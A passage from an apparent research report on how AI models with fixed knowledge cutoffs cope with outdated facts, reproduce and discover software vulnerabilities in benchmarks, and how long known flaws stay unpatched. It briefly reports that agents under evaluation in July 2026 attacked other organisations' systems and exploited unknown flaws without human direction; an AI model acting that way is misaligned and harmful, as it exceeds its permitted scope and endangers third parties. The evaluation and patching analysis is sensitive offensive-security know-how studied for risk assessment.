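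The position of the question matters too. An agent usually sees the question first and then thousands of words of web pages. When the researchers repeated the full prompt after each opened page, the models corrected 41 of 157 failures on a task that required finding the outdated line in a list of facts. Similarly, *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that models used a correction more often if it named the question it applied to. Agent software can repeat the prompt and word corrections this way without changing any weights.

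### How small losses add up over a long task

To use one changed fact correctly, an agent has to get past all four points of failure. Suppose that it searches when it should with probability 0.98, finds a current page with probability 0.95, reads the relevant part with probability 0.97 and uses what it read with probability 0.98. These figures are invented, and each applies only if the previous steps succeeded. The probability of getting the fact right is then:

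0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.885

If a task depends on ten such facts and the errors are independent, the agent gets all of them right with probability 0.885¹⁰, or about 29%. The table also shows two possible improvements. The first halves the probability of failure at each of the four points. The second leaves these probabilities unchanged, but 80% of the errors are detected and the agent gets one more attempt at each of those facts.

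| | One fact right | All ten right | All twenty right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 88.5% | 29.5% | 8.7% |
| Half the losses at each point | 94.1% | 54.6% | 29.8% |
| Second attempt after 80% of errors | 96.6% | 71.1% | 50.5% |

In this example, noticing errors helps more than halving them. Programming therefore does better than work such as legal summaries, where an outdated rule produces no error message. The calculation underestimates success on tasks where a few wrong facts do no harm. Errors may also cluster, for example when one outdated page causes several, and this makes an error-free task more likely than the table suggests.

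### Fine-tuning and editing as alternatives

Another way to update a model is to change its weights. This produces a new model, but comparing it with retrieval shows what a user loses by leaving the weights alone. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compared the two approaches using 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, in ten subject areas such as politics, company leadership and product releases. All the models it tested had earlier cutoffs.

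Some of the current questions needed one dated fact ("Who was the world's richest person on August 20, 2025?"), others needed several facts about the same subject, and the hardest required combining facts about different subjects. The test also included 111 questions about events before 2024 and 817 general questions whose answers don't change, to check whether an update damaged the model's existing knowledge.

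The researchers applied every method to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT locate and change the weights associated with a fact. WISE stores its edits in a separate part of the model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of additional weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Before 2024 | One dated fact | Several dates | Several subjects | General questions |
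|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.95 | 11.31 | 1.38 | 1.69 | 45.53 |
| ROME | 10.81 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 44.92 |
| MEMIT | 25.23 | 7.99 | 1.38 | 0.00 | 42.59 |
| WISE | 46.85 | 11.11 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 46.51 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.14 | 71.15 | 4.13 | 10.17 | 40.27 |
| Single search | 10.81 | 80.31 | 39.91 | 16.95 | 45.41 |
| Repeated search | 6.31 | 64.52 | 47.25 | 32.20 | 47.98 |
| Chronos | 50.45 | 92.40 | 63.76 | 61.02 | 50.55 |

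None of the editing methods improved answers to questions about single facts, and two damaged older knowledge. Later edits can overwrite earlier ones. The world's richest person changed four times in the first half of 2024, but the model edited with WISE named Elon Musk for every date. Fine-tuning taught the model many individual facts, but the model could rarely combine them, and its scores on older and general questions fell.

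Retrieval did much better on current questions, but its low scores on events before 2024 are misleading. The prompt told the model to use only the retrieved facts, and the collection contained none from before 2024. The model probably still knew many of the answers but was not allowed to use them.

Chronos, the researchers' method, avoids this problem by asking the model to add relevant events it remembers from training. Chronos then arranges all the facts on a timeline and searches again if something is missing. When the researchers removed the step that adds remembered events, GPT-4o, a larger model, fell from 63.96% to 6.31% on older questions. So a frozen model's old knowledge is still useful if the software lets the model combine it with new documents.

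Two features of the test favour retrieval. The collection contained exactly the facts the questions required, whereas a web search also returns a lot of other material. And LoRA with 513 facts is modest training, so a developer who trained a model on months of new text might get better results, at a much higher cost.

Chronos ranks facts by how well they match the query and how close they are to the date in question:

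Score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ/τ)

Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period the question asks about, or zero if the fact falls within that period. The constant τ, set to 180 days, controls how quickly a fact loses value as Δ grows. The constant α, set to 0.75, gives similarity three times the weight of time.

Suppose every fact about the world's richest person has a similarity of 0.80 to the question about 20 August 2025. That figure is invented, but the dates below come from the test.

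| Fact | Δ in days | exp(−Δ/180) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Ellison, from 10 September 2025 | 21 | 0.890 | 0.822 |
| Elon Musk, from 11 September 2025 | 22 | 0.885 | 0.821 |
| Elon Musk, from 8 June 2024 | 438 | 0.088 | 0.622 |
| Bernard Arnault, from 2 April 2024 | 505 | 0.060 | 0.615 |

The third fact is the right one, because Musk held the position from June 2024 until September 2025. The formula ranks it below two later changes because it measures only distance in time and does not account for a person holding the position until the next change. A system that used only the top result would answer Ellison, who took the lead three weeks after the date in question. Chronos retrieves four facts per search and sorts them by date, so the model can identify who held the position in August.

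For a question about the present, no fact can be later than the date asked about, so the formula favours the newest facts. Removing the time-based ranking lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 96.30% to 92.01% on questions about one dated fact and from 71.19% to 59.32% on questions that combined several subjects.

### What improves with stronger models

Stronger models handle outdated information better. In the *HoH* test, an outdated passage lowered the largest model's score by 22.5 points and the smallest model's by 39.3. When Walters and colleagues asked models to find the outdated line in a list of facts, GLM-5.3-Flash missed it in 1.9% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 17.4% and Qwen3-8B in 33.1%. GLM's weights are public, so someone who downloads them today can keep a model that makes few errors of this kind.

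Small models have trouble even when the search succeeds. With the right Wikipedia page in the prompt, Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, while gpt-oss-20b accepted 1 of 50. Small models also gain less from searching repeatedly. In *RAG or Learning?*, repeated searching raised GPT-4o's accuracy on single dated facts from 86.74% to 93.37% but lowered the small Llama model's accuracy from 80.31% to 64.52%.

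Small models also search less, even though they know less. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on successful searches by a version with 32 billion. The small model searched 1.89 times per question, compared with 3.02 for the large one, and often guessed instead. When the researchers kept only the training examples that relied on search throughout, the small model's score on one test rose from 47.9 to 57.6, close to that of an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. A developer has to do this training before release, but agent software can get part of the effect by searching automatically.

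Even the strongest models still have difficulty with conflicting documents, as Hu and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 also did much worse with other companies' search tools than with OpenAI's own, so a capable model can lose accuracy when its search provider changes. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that answered 40.3% of the questions correctly, did about equally well with an independent search service and with a substitute for OpenAI's search. A better search engine may help a model of that size little until the model can make better use of the pages it finds.

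## Does a model need recent knowledge to work on security flaws?

In tests on real software, models have done almost as well on flaws disclosed after their knowledge cutoff as on older ones. The gaps in these tests are only months long, so performance could still decline more over several years. A model from early 2026 will be missing roughly 150,000 disclosed flaws by 2029.

### Flaws from before and after the cutoff

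To measure the value of recent knowledge, researchers would ideally train two copies of a model that differ only in their cutoff. This is too expensive with large models, but researchers can use disclosure dates as a natural experiment by comparing a model's performance on flaws disclosed before and after its cutoff. The training data may describe the older flaws and their fixes, but it can't describe flaws disclosed after the cutoff. If the model's success depends on having seen such descriptions, it should do worse on the newer flaws.

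The comparison has become routine. *JavaVulBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot flaws in Java code, includes a program that labels flaws from before a model's cutoff "risky", because the model may have memorised them, and later ones "clean".

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source programs, all found by Google's automatic testing service and disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. The programs have a median of 387,491 lines of code. An agent received a program's source code from before the flaw was fixed and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It then had to reproduce the flaw, which means producing an input that crashes the old program but not the fixed one. This difference shows that the input triggered the right flaw.

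| Model | Flaws disclosed before the cutoff | Flaws disclosed after it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cutoff had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws.

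All four models are from 2025 and failed most of the tasks, so their results may not apply to more capable agents. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two stronger models on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs cloud servers and Android phones. Each agent received the developers' fix and had to crash an unfixed kernel on a simulated computer, without internet access. Both models' training data ended on 30 September 2024. GPT-5.1 Codex, at a medium reasoning setting, reproduced 48.3% of the 58 older flaws and 45.2% of the 42 newer ones. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at its highest setting, reproduced 58.6% of the older flaws and 52.4% of the newer ones. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.84 and 0.55).

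Much of this could be luck. In a second run of the same experiment, Codex Max reproduced 52 of the 100 flaws, compared with 56 in the first, and its result changed on 18 of them. Its six-point decline across the cutoff is only slightly larger than the four-point difference between the two runs.

Pu and colleagues also looked at cases in which an agent's first program succeeded, which might indicate that the agent remembered a published solution. Across both models, 6 of these 16 cases (38%) involved flaws corrected after the cutoff. That is close to the 42% share of such flaws in the whole set, so memory can't explain all of these successes.

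In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku on 15 flaws from before their cutoffs and 15 from after. GPT-4o repaired five of the older flaws and six of the newer ones, while Haiku repaired three and two. GPT-4o reproduced one older flaw and no newer ones, and Haiku reproduced none at all. Each difference is a single flaw, and with so few flaws the test could have revealed only a very large drop in performance.

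*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested newer models on the different task of finding the flaw that a change to a program had introduced. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.3 each found about three in four flaws. For five models, the study could compare flaws from before and after the model's cutoff. Four of them found a smaller share of the later flaws, by several percentage points, and GPT-6 Sol found a slightly larger share, but every difference was smaller than the margin of error.

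The difference between two generations of a model was much clearer. Under the same conditions, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed and missed only four that the older model had found.

### Repairing crashes

The best evidence that older flaws are easier for a model comes from work on repairing them. For a test called Live-kBench, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, collected 534 Linux kernel crashes reported between April 2024 and December 2025. An agent received the crash report, the code and a program that triggers the crash, and could test its repairs. The researchers counted how many repairs stopped the crash, and how many of them a language model also judged to have the same structure and logic as the kernel developers' own fix.

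The training data for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended in January 2025. The results are averages over ten attempts for Gemini and three for Claude.

| | Corrected before the cutoff | Corrected after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro: crash stopped | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: matched the developers' repair | 16.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: crash stopped | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: matched the developers' repair | 13.3% | 11.3% |

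Both models did worse on newer crashes by both measures. Huang and colleagues put the advantage for older crashes at up to 25% in relative terms. When Gemini had ten attempts at each crash, at least one repair matched the developers' for 33.0% of the older crashes and 26.3% of the newer ones, a difference of 6.7 percentage points.

The study calls the difference significant but doesn't report a statistical test. Its percentages imply 218 older crashes and 316 newer ones. On single attempts, Gemini stopped 171 of the older crashes and 228 of the newer ones. A standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.10, and the same test on matching repairs (34 older, 41 newer) gives about 0.39. The averages over ten attempts are less noisy, so the decline may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 25% suggests.

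The pattern fits memorisation. For Gemini, the share of repairs that matched the developers' fix fell by about 19% in relative terms, while the share of working repairs fell by only 6%. A model that saw the developers' fix in training should be more likely to reproduce it closely, but a model can find another way to stop the crash without having seen that fix. Some of these alternatives are poor, because agents sometimes just skip the faulty code, but they did this with older crashes too.

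The newer crashes may also have been harder. About 15% of them were in parts of the kernel where none of the older crashes occurred, while only 6% of the older crashes were in parts with no newer ones. However, the developers' fixes were typically similar in size for both groups.

In most of these comparisons, models did slightly worse on newer flaws. This was true of both models in the kernel study, both models in Live-kBench and four of the five in code review, but only one of the four in *CyberGym*. Models in the same test worked on the same flaws, so these aren't 13 independent results. Performance most likely declines by a few points in the first year after the cutoff, which would leave most of the ability in place.

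### What the agent reads and what it remembers

The differences are probably small because agents don't have to remember the program they are working on. The researchers give them the source code of the version that contains the flaw. If developers have rewritten a function since the model's training, the agent reads the new function, much as a programming agent can look up a changed interface in the installed files. It can also run the program to see how it behaves.

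A model's ability to read code and recognise mistakes comes from its weights, and the main kinds of mistake change slowly. Wang and colleagues chose memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. They cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that more than 70% of the most serious flaws are of this kind. A model that learned to recognise them from code written before 2024 can recognise them in code written later.

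An agent does benefit greatly from knowing what to look for. Wang and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-4.1 four different amounts of information about the same flaws:

- **Level 0:** only the source code.
- **Level 1:** the code and the short description. This is the main test.
- **Level 2:** in addition, a crash report that shows where in the code the failure occurs.
- **Level 3:** in addition, the developers' correction. An attacker is in this position when a correction is public but many users haven't installed it.

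GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0. Adding a description of about two dozen words at level 1 raised the rate to 9.4%, and the extra information at levels 2 and 3 raised it well above that. The level 0 figure understates what the agent can find because it counts only the flaw the researchers had in mind, not other flaws in the same program.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *BountyBench*, using 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. With no hint, the best of eight agents found 12.5% of the flaws in up to three attempts. When agents received the full report and had to prove that the flaw was real, the best one succeeded on 67.5% of them. When agents received only a hint about the general category of the weakness, the total value of the flaws that the eight agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

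In the kernel study, Codex Max also reproduced a larger share of flaws when the developers' notes on their fixes gave more information, as one would expect. It reproduced 6 of 13 flaws (46%) when the note didn't mention a problem, 44 of 79 (56%) when it did, and 6 of 8 (75%) when it also explained how to trigger the problem. The first and last groups are small.

A description therefore matters far more than the date of the flaw. How much a frozen model loses depends on whether it can get that description. For a known flaw, the description is public and short, so it is easy to retrieve. In one *BountyBench* run, Anthropic's Claude Code received the title of a flaw in curl, a program for transferring data, and fetched the official notice about it from the curl website.

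A model without internet access may recall a flaw from before its cutoff, but it can't list the flaws that became public later. The before-and-after tests don't measure this disadvantage, because the researchers supplied the same kind of information about every flaw, whatever its date.

### Flaws that nobody has disclosed

A model doesn't need recent vulnerability reports to find an unknown flaw, because no report describes it yet. Wang and colleagues found their first unknown flaws by accident, when agents trying to reproduce known ones sometimes produced inputs that also crashed the patched program. Of 759 such inputs, 35 also crashed the latest version, and the researchers traced these to nine unknown flaws. Other inputs showed that 18 past fixes had been incomplete.

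The researchers then ran agents on the current versions of 431 open-source projects, with no description of any flaw. GPT-4.1, whose training data had ended around a year earlier, found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that GPT-4.1 also found. These brought the total to 34.

In the level 0 test, which gives the agent no description of the flaw, GPT-4.1 found 5 of the 142 flaws disclosed after its cutoff. That is 3.5%, the same as its rate for all 1,507 flaws. Five is a small number, but there is no sign that the agent searched newer code less successfully.

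In *BountyBench*, $7,920 of the $9,700 in rewards was for flaws disclosed after the cutoff of the model that found them. This result is less impressive given that companies had disclosed 85% of the flaws in 2024 or 2025, so many were too recent for the models to have read about. The total also counts a flaw again each time another agent found it. Still, the result shows that agents can find flaws without having read about them.

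The nine flaws that the agents found by accident had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. If flaws keep surviving this long, many of those found in 2028 are already in code that a model from early 2026 was trained on. For these flaws, the model's training text may be quite up to date on the program and lack only the information that it is flawed.

Agents have become much better at this work since 2025. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software vulnerabilities, reports that agents can now find flaws in real software, confirm them and write fixes without human help. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating turned to other organisations' systems without human direction, and found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities there. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates them, independently confirmed this.

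Open-weight models are close behind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed GLM 5.3, released in August 2026, as the most capable open-weight model so far. On a test of web browser flaws, it produced working attacks at a rate close to that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This took the kind of skills that the before-and-after tests found to be largely independent of the date. Nobody has yet tested how well those skills carry over to the software of 2029.

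### How large a decline could these tests miss?

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that nothing changed. GPT-4.1 reproduced 8 of 142 newer flaws, and a different sample of 142 might easily have given 5 or 12. The Wilson formula gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here *p* is the observed rate of 0.0563, *n* is 142, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula becomes (0.0699 ± 0.0403) / 1.027, or 2.9% to 10.7%.

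GPT-4.1's rate on older flaws was 9.7%. The interval includes both 9.7% and 4.9%, so its ability may not have declined at all or may have halved. If the true rate had halved, a test of this size would have produced a significant result only about half the time.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same formula gives an interval of 7% to 21% on newer flaws. Half of its earlier rate would be 6%, so its rate probably did not halve. GPT-5's interval of 4.2% to 14.4% only just excludes a halving. In the kernel study, the interval for Codex Max is 38% to 67%, so its rate could have fallen substantially from 58.6% or risen.

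Combining results from several models doesn't solve the problem if the models all worked on the same few flaws. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had 16 results for flaws disclosed after a model's cutoff, but they covered only three flaws. The paper gives no combined rate because it would have reflected the difficulty of those three.

The difficulty of flaws can change with the date even in a large sample. Automatic testing tools have searched popular programs for years and probably found many of the easy flaws early, so those found in 2025 may be harder on average. But some of them may be easy mistakes in new code. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the cutoff if newer flaws are harder and hides it if they are easier.

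Researchers have checked whether older and newer flaws differ in difficulty. In *CyberGym*, the inputs that trigger older and newer flaws were similar in length, and input length is a rough measure of difficulty. In the kernel study, flaws that depend on the exact timing of several operations made up 24% of each group. Codex Max reproduced only 29% of such flaws and 64% of the others, so an uneven split could have skewed the comparison. These similarities make a hidden difference less likely but don't rule one out.

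The cutoffs are uncertain too. If a model's effective cutoff for security reports is a year earlier than the stated one, it never read about many of the flaws in the "before" group, and the two groups will look more alike than they should. Later stages of training can also move the effective cutoff later by adding newer material. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, gives the example of Grok 4.6, whose supplementary training used data from as late as June 2026.

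The main limitation is that the gaps are short. GPT-4.1's training data ended on 31 May 2024, and the newest flaw in *CyberGym* dates from April 2025, less than 11 months later. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest gap is about six months. The longest gap is about 11 months in Live-kBench and less than 14 in the kernel study. A model from early 2026 that is still in use in 2029 will be about three years out of date.

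Some evidence suggests a larger decline over that time. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study in which models had to name the file responsible for a bug from the bug report alone. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of bugs in well-known projects, but only up to 53% of the time on other projects. Familiarity with a program helps a model guess where to look. A copy in 2029 will encounter programs that didn't exist when it was trained, and familiar ones that developers have reorganised. An agent that can search the code will often find the right place anyway, but it may need more attempts or run out of time.

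### A test over several years

No published study appears to have tracked one model's success on security flaws for several years after its cutoff. Researchers usually test new models, and *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that these have only months of tasks from after their cutoffs. By the time enough newer flaws have accumulated, researchers have moved on to other models.

Researchers could run the test now with an old open-weight model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a good candidate because its stated cutoff is June 2024, which leaves two and a half years of later flaws to test it on. GLM 5.3 would be more relevant to current risks, but its developer, Z.ai, doesn't state a cutoff, and neither do DeepSeek, Qwen or Moonshot. Researchers would first have to estimate cutoffs for their models.

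The researchers would keep the weights, agent software and time limits fixed and group the flaws by the half-year of their disclosure. They could get new flaws from a source like Live-kBench, which collects kernel crashes every week. All the flaws should come from after the model's cutoff, so that it can't have memorised any of them and only the age of its general knowledge varies. Running the test with and without web search would show how much of any lost performance retrieval restores.

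A second model with a later cutoff could show whether the flaws themselves had become harder. It would have to be new enough to have been trained after all the disclosures, so that its own knowledge covers both groups. The percentages in this example are invented:

| | Flaws from late 2024 | Flaws from early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, cutoff June 2024 | 40% | 32% | −8 points |
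| New model, cutoff June 2026 | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

The new model's decline suggests that the later flaws are harder, which would account for about five points of the old model's eight-point decline. The remaining three would be the estimated effect of the old model's age. This assumes that harder flaws lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true if one model is much stronger.

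Such a test would need many more flaws than existing tests include. Researchers would need about 390 flaws in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a decline from 50% to 40%, and about 1,600 for a decline from 50% to 45%. Among the tests with published counts, the largest group of newer flaws is the 316 crashes in Live-kBench, and the kernel study had 42. Trying each flaw several times would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't replace a larger sample, because most of the variation comes from differences between the flaws.

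## How long do known vulnerabilities stay open on real systems?

The tests described so far used software that researchers had deliberately left unfixed. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can use a known vulnerability only on systems that still run the faulty version. Organisations usually fix a dangerous flaw on most of their machines within a month, but some machines stay vulnerable for a year or longer.

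### From disclosure to installation

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it to the software's maker, who confirms it and writes a patch, ideally by the time the flaw is made public. Users then have to install the patch, and outsiders can rarely see when they do.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to date the earlier stages from public records. Of 3,758 flaws with evidence of use in attacks, only 590 had a dated patch record. Where the patch came after disclosure, the median delay was 13.3 days. In 147 cases, the patch and the disclosure had the same time stamp. Red Hat and Microsoft supplied 532 of the 590 patch dates, so the figures describe large companies with good records better than software in general.

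Other software takes longer. Li and Paxson found that 26.4% of about 3,000 flaws had no patch 30 days after disclosure, according to the summary in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026). *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median wait of 117 days for a safe release of open-source libraries in the Apache family.

A patch may also have to pass through several companies. A Linux kernel patch, for example, reaches an Android phone only after it has been added to Android's version of the kernel and the phone's maker has sent out an update. *Aftershock* (2026) followed eight cases in which a patch reached a device. All eight took more than 60 days, and four took more than 180. This sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and it leaves out devices that never received the patch.

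### How quickly organisations install patches

The best figures concern flaws that attackers have already used. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has listed such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue since November 2021. CISA added 245 entries in 2025, and the catalogue ended the year with 1,484, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*. By early November 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy counted 1,766.

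A yearly data breach report from Verizon, a US telecoms company, examines how organisations deal with these flaws. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median number of catalogued flaws an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16.

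Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, counts each flaw separately on each machine. The appendix to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives the share of these cases still open after CISA listed the flaw:

| Days since listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
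| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Patching beyond the first month improved until 2024, then fell back to roughly its 2023 level. The 9% still open in 2025 amounts to about 47 million cases. That share fell by only 0.7 percentage points over the last twelve weeks tracked, so hardly anyone was still patching them.

Organisations fully fix only 26% of flaws yet close 91% of cases within a year, probably because Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has dealt with every affected machine. A company that patches 990 of its 1,000 laptops has closed 99% of its cases without fully fixing the flaw. This difference in counting probably explains why Qualys reports a median of only 9 days from detection to repair, a figure that also leaves out cases still open.

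Some products take far longer to fix. The median repair time was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs network equipment, and 530 days for one in ActiveMQ, which passes messages between applications. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that development tools had the largest share of unfixed machines.

Qualys drew its figures from more than 10,000 organisations that pay to have their machines scanned. Small firms and home users are probably slower to patch, and flaws that CISA hasn't listed probably stay open longer even at these organisations. Qualys also observed flaws listed late in each period for less than a year, which makes the end of the curve look slightly better than it is. The choice of flaws affects the figures too, since in the main part of the same report just under 12% of critical cases were open after 90 days in 2025. Qualys sells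 automated patching, so its claim that human staff can no longer cope deserves more suspicion than its counts.

### When attacks begin

Software flaws are now the most common way into an organisation's network. They were the starting point in 31% of the breaches for which Verizon knew the entry route, and in 32% of those in a report by Google and its investigation unit Mandiant, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

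Estimates of how soon attackers use a flaw vary widely. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* gives a mean of 7 days before the patch. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* gives a median of 80 days from publication of the CVE entry to the first evidence of an attack, down from 120 in 2025. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report a median of 298 days after disclosure, excluding 69 flaws for which evidence of an attack came before disclosure.

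Part of the difference comes from using a mean instead of a median. Suppose attackers use nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it. The median is 10 days after the patch, but the mean is (9 × 10 − 160) / 10 = −7, or 7 days before it. Qualys examined 52 prominent flaws and found a real case like the tenth, which attackers had used 182 days before disclosure.

The samples also differ. *M-Trends* draws on Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks, in which skilled groups often use unknown vulnerabilities. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's sample are in systems for managing websites, mostly in WordPress plugins. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy usually had only the date a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. In their first attempt, 40% of the supposed attack dates were dates when somebody had published demonstration code.

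The share of flaws that attackers use before disclosure depends just as much on the sample. Attackers used half of Qualys's 52 flaws before disclosure, but GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, which compares several catalogues, found that only 111 of 3,078 flaws (4%) had appeared in a catalogue before their CVE entry was published. Google counted only 90 zero-days in use during 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

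In VulnCheck's data, the delays vary widely. Of the 495 flaws it added to its own catalogue in the first half of 2026, 23% had evidence of attacks by the day of publication. Evidence appeared within the next month for 15% and later in the first year for 32%. The other 30% were more than a year old, including 11% that were more than four years old.

These are ages at the first known attack, and attackers keep using flaws long after that. In February 2026, CISA's catalogue contained about 1,500 flaws, and attackers had used 65% of them in the previous year, according to CyberScoop. CISA had added only 245 during 2025, so most of the flaws in use had been on the list for longer. Newly added flaws can also be old. In June 2026, CISA's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026) announced the addition of a Linux flaw with a 2022 CVE number. But *We ran the numbers on CISA's catalogue*, by the company Everywan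 (2026), found that 123 of the 201 flaws added so far that year had 2026 numbers.

Disclosing a flaw attracts attackers. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite research by Bilge and Dumitraş, who used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After the flaws became public, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

### A formula for what remains open

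A simple formula describes the share of affected machines that are still open *t* days after disclosure:

S(t) = a + (1 − a) × 2^(−t/h)

Here *a* is the floor, the share of machines that nobody ever updates. The half-life *h* is the time owners take to patch half of the other machines.

Qualys's data for 2025 suggest a floor of about 9% on the share of vulnerabilities still open, and Verizon's median of 43 days can serve as the half-life for the rest. One year is about 8.5 half-lives, so the share still open after a year is 0.09 + 0.91 × 2^(−8.5), or 9.3%. The table also includes the two slow products, using their own medians and the same floor.

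| Half-life | Open after one year | Open after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days (Verizon's median) | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| 232 days (Cisco IOS XE) | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| 530 days (ActiveMQ) | 65.5% | 30.7% |

With the 43-day half-life, almost every vulnerability still open after a year is part of the floor, which is the least certain number in the formula. In Qualys's data, the share open after a year ranged from 5.1% to 18.0%, and the data don't follow machines for three years. Owners eventually replace old machines, which lowers the floor. But some devices are so old that their makers no longer issue patches, and CISA published a directive about such equipment in 2026.

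The formula fits the first months badly. With a half-life of 43 days, it predicts that 67% of machines will still be open after 28 days, but the real figure in 2025 was 35%. At 182 days it predicts 13.8%, close to the real 13.4%. Patching starts faster than the formula predicts and then slows, because the machines that are easy to update get patched first. This matters little when estimating how many machines are still open after several years.

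### A remembered list and a current one

Suppose a frozen model without retrieval remembers flaws that became public at a steady rate over the three years before its cutoff. With a 9% floor and a 43-day half-life, S(t) averages 14% over those three years, so that share of the affected machines is open at the cutoff. Three years later, when every flaw is between three and six years old, the average is 9%. With the same floor and a 232-day half-life, the average falls from 36% to 10%.

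By this measure, the remembered list loses between a third and three quarters of its value. Almost all of the loss comes from flaws disclosed shortly before the cutoff, because the value of older ones was already near its minimum. The model's knowledge thins out towards the cutoff, so it probably also knows least about these recent flaws.

In 2029, the model's list of vulnerabilities can again cover the latest three years of disclosures if it uses retrieval. If organisations patch as fast as before, an average of 14% of the affected machines will be unpatched, the same as at the cutoff. The figure is also 14% for a model trained in 2029 that reads the same notices, because the calculation doesn't depend on the training date.

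Faster patching would make the list less useful to both models. Halving the half-life would lower the average from 14% to 12%, and halving the floor would lower it to 10%. So, at least with these figures, neglected machines contribute more to the average than slow but steady patching does.

The calculation treats every flaw as equally useful and every machine as equally easy to reach, although attackers use only a small fraction of disclosed flaws. It also assumes that the model finds the right notice and can act on it. Even so, it shows that without retrieval the list loses value as owners patch or replace their machines, and that with retrieval its value depends on how many flaws become public and how quickly owners fix them.

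### What AI-assisted discovery changed in 2026

Disclosed flaws have increased faster than known attacks. VulnCheck counted 45% more new CVE entries in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, but only 10% more flaws with new evidence of attacks. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025. The number of newly exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of new CVE entries, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The 1.4% figure may rise, because evidence of attacks often appears months or years after a flaw is published.

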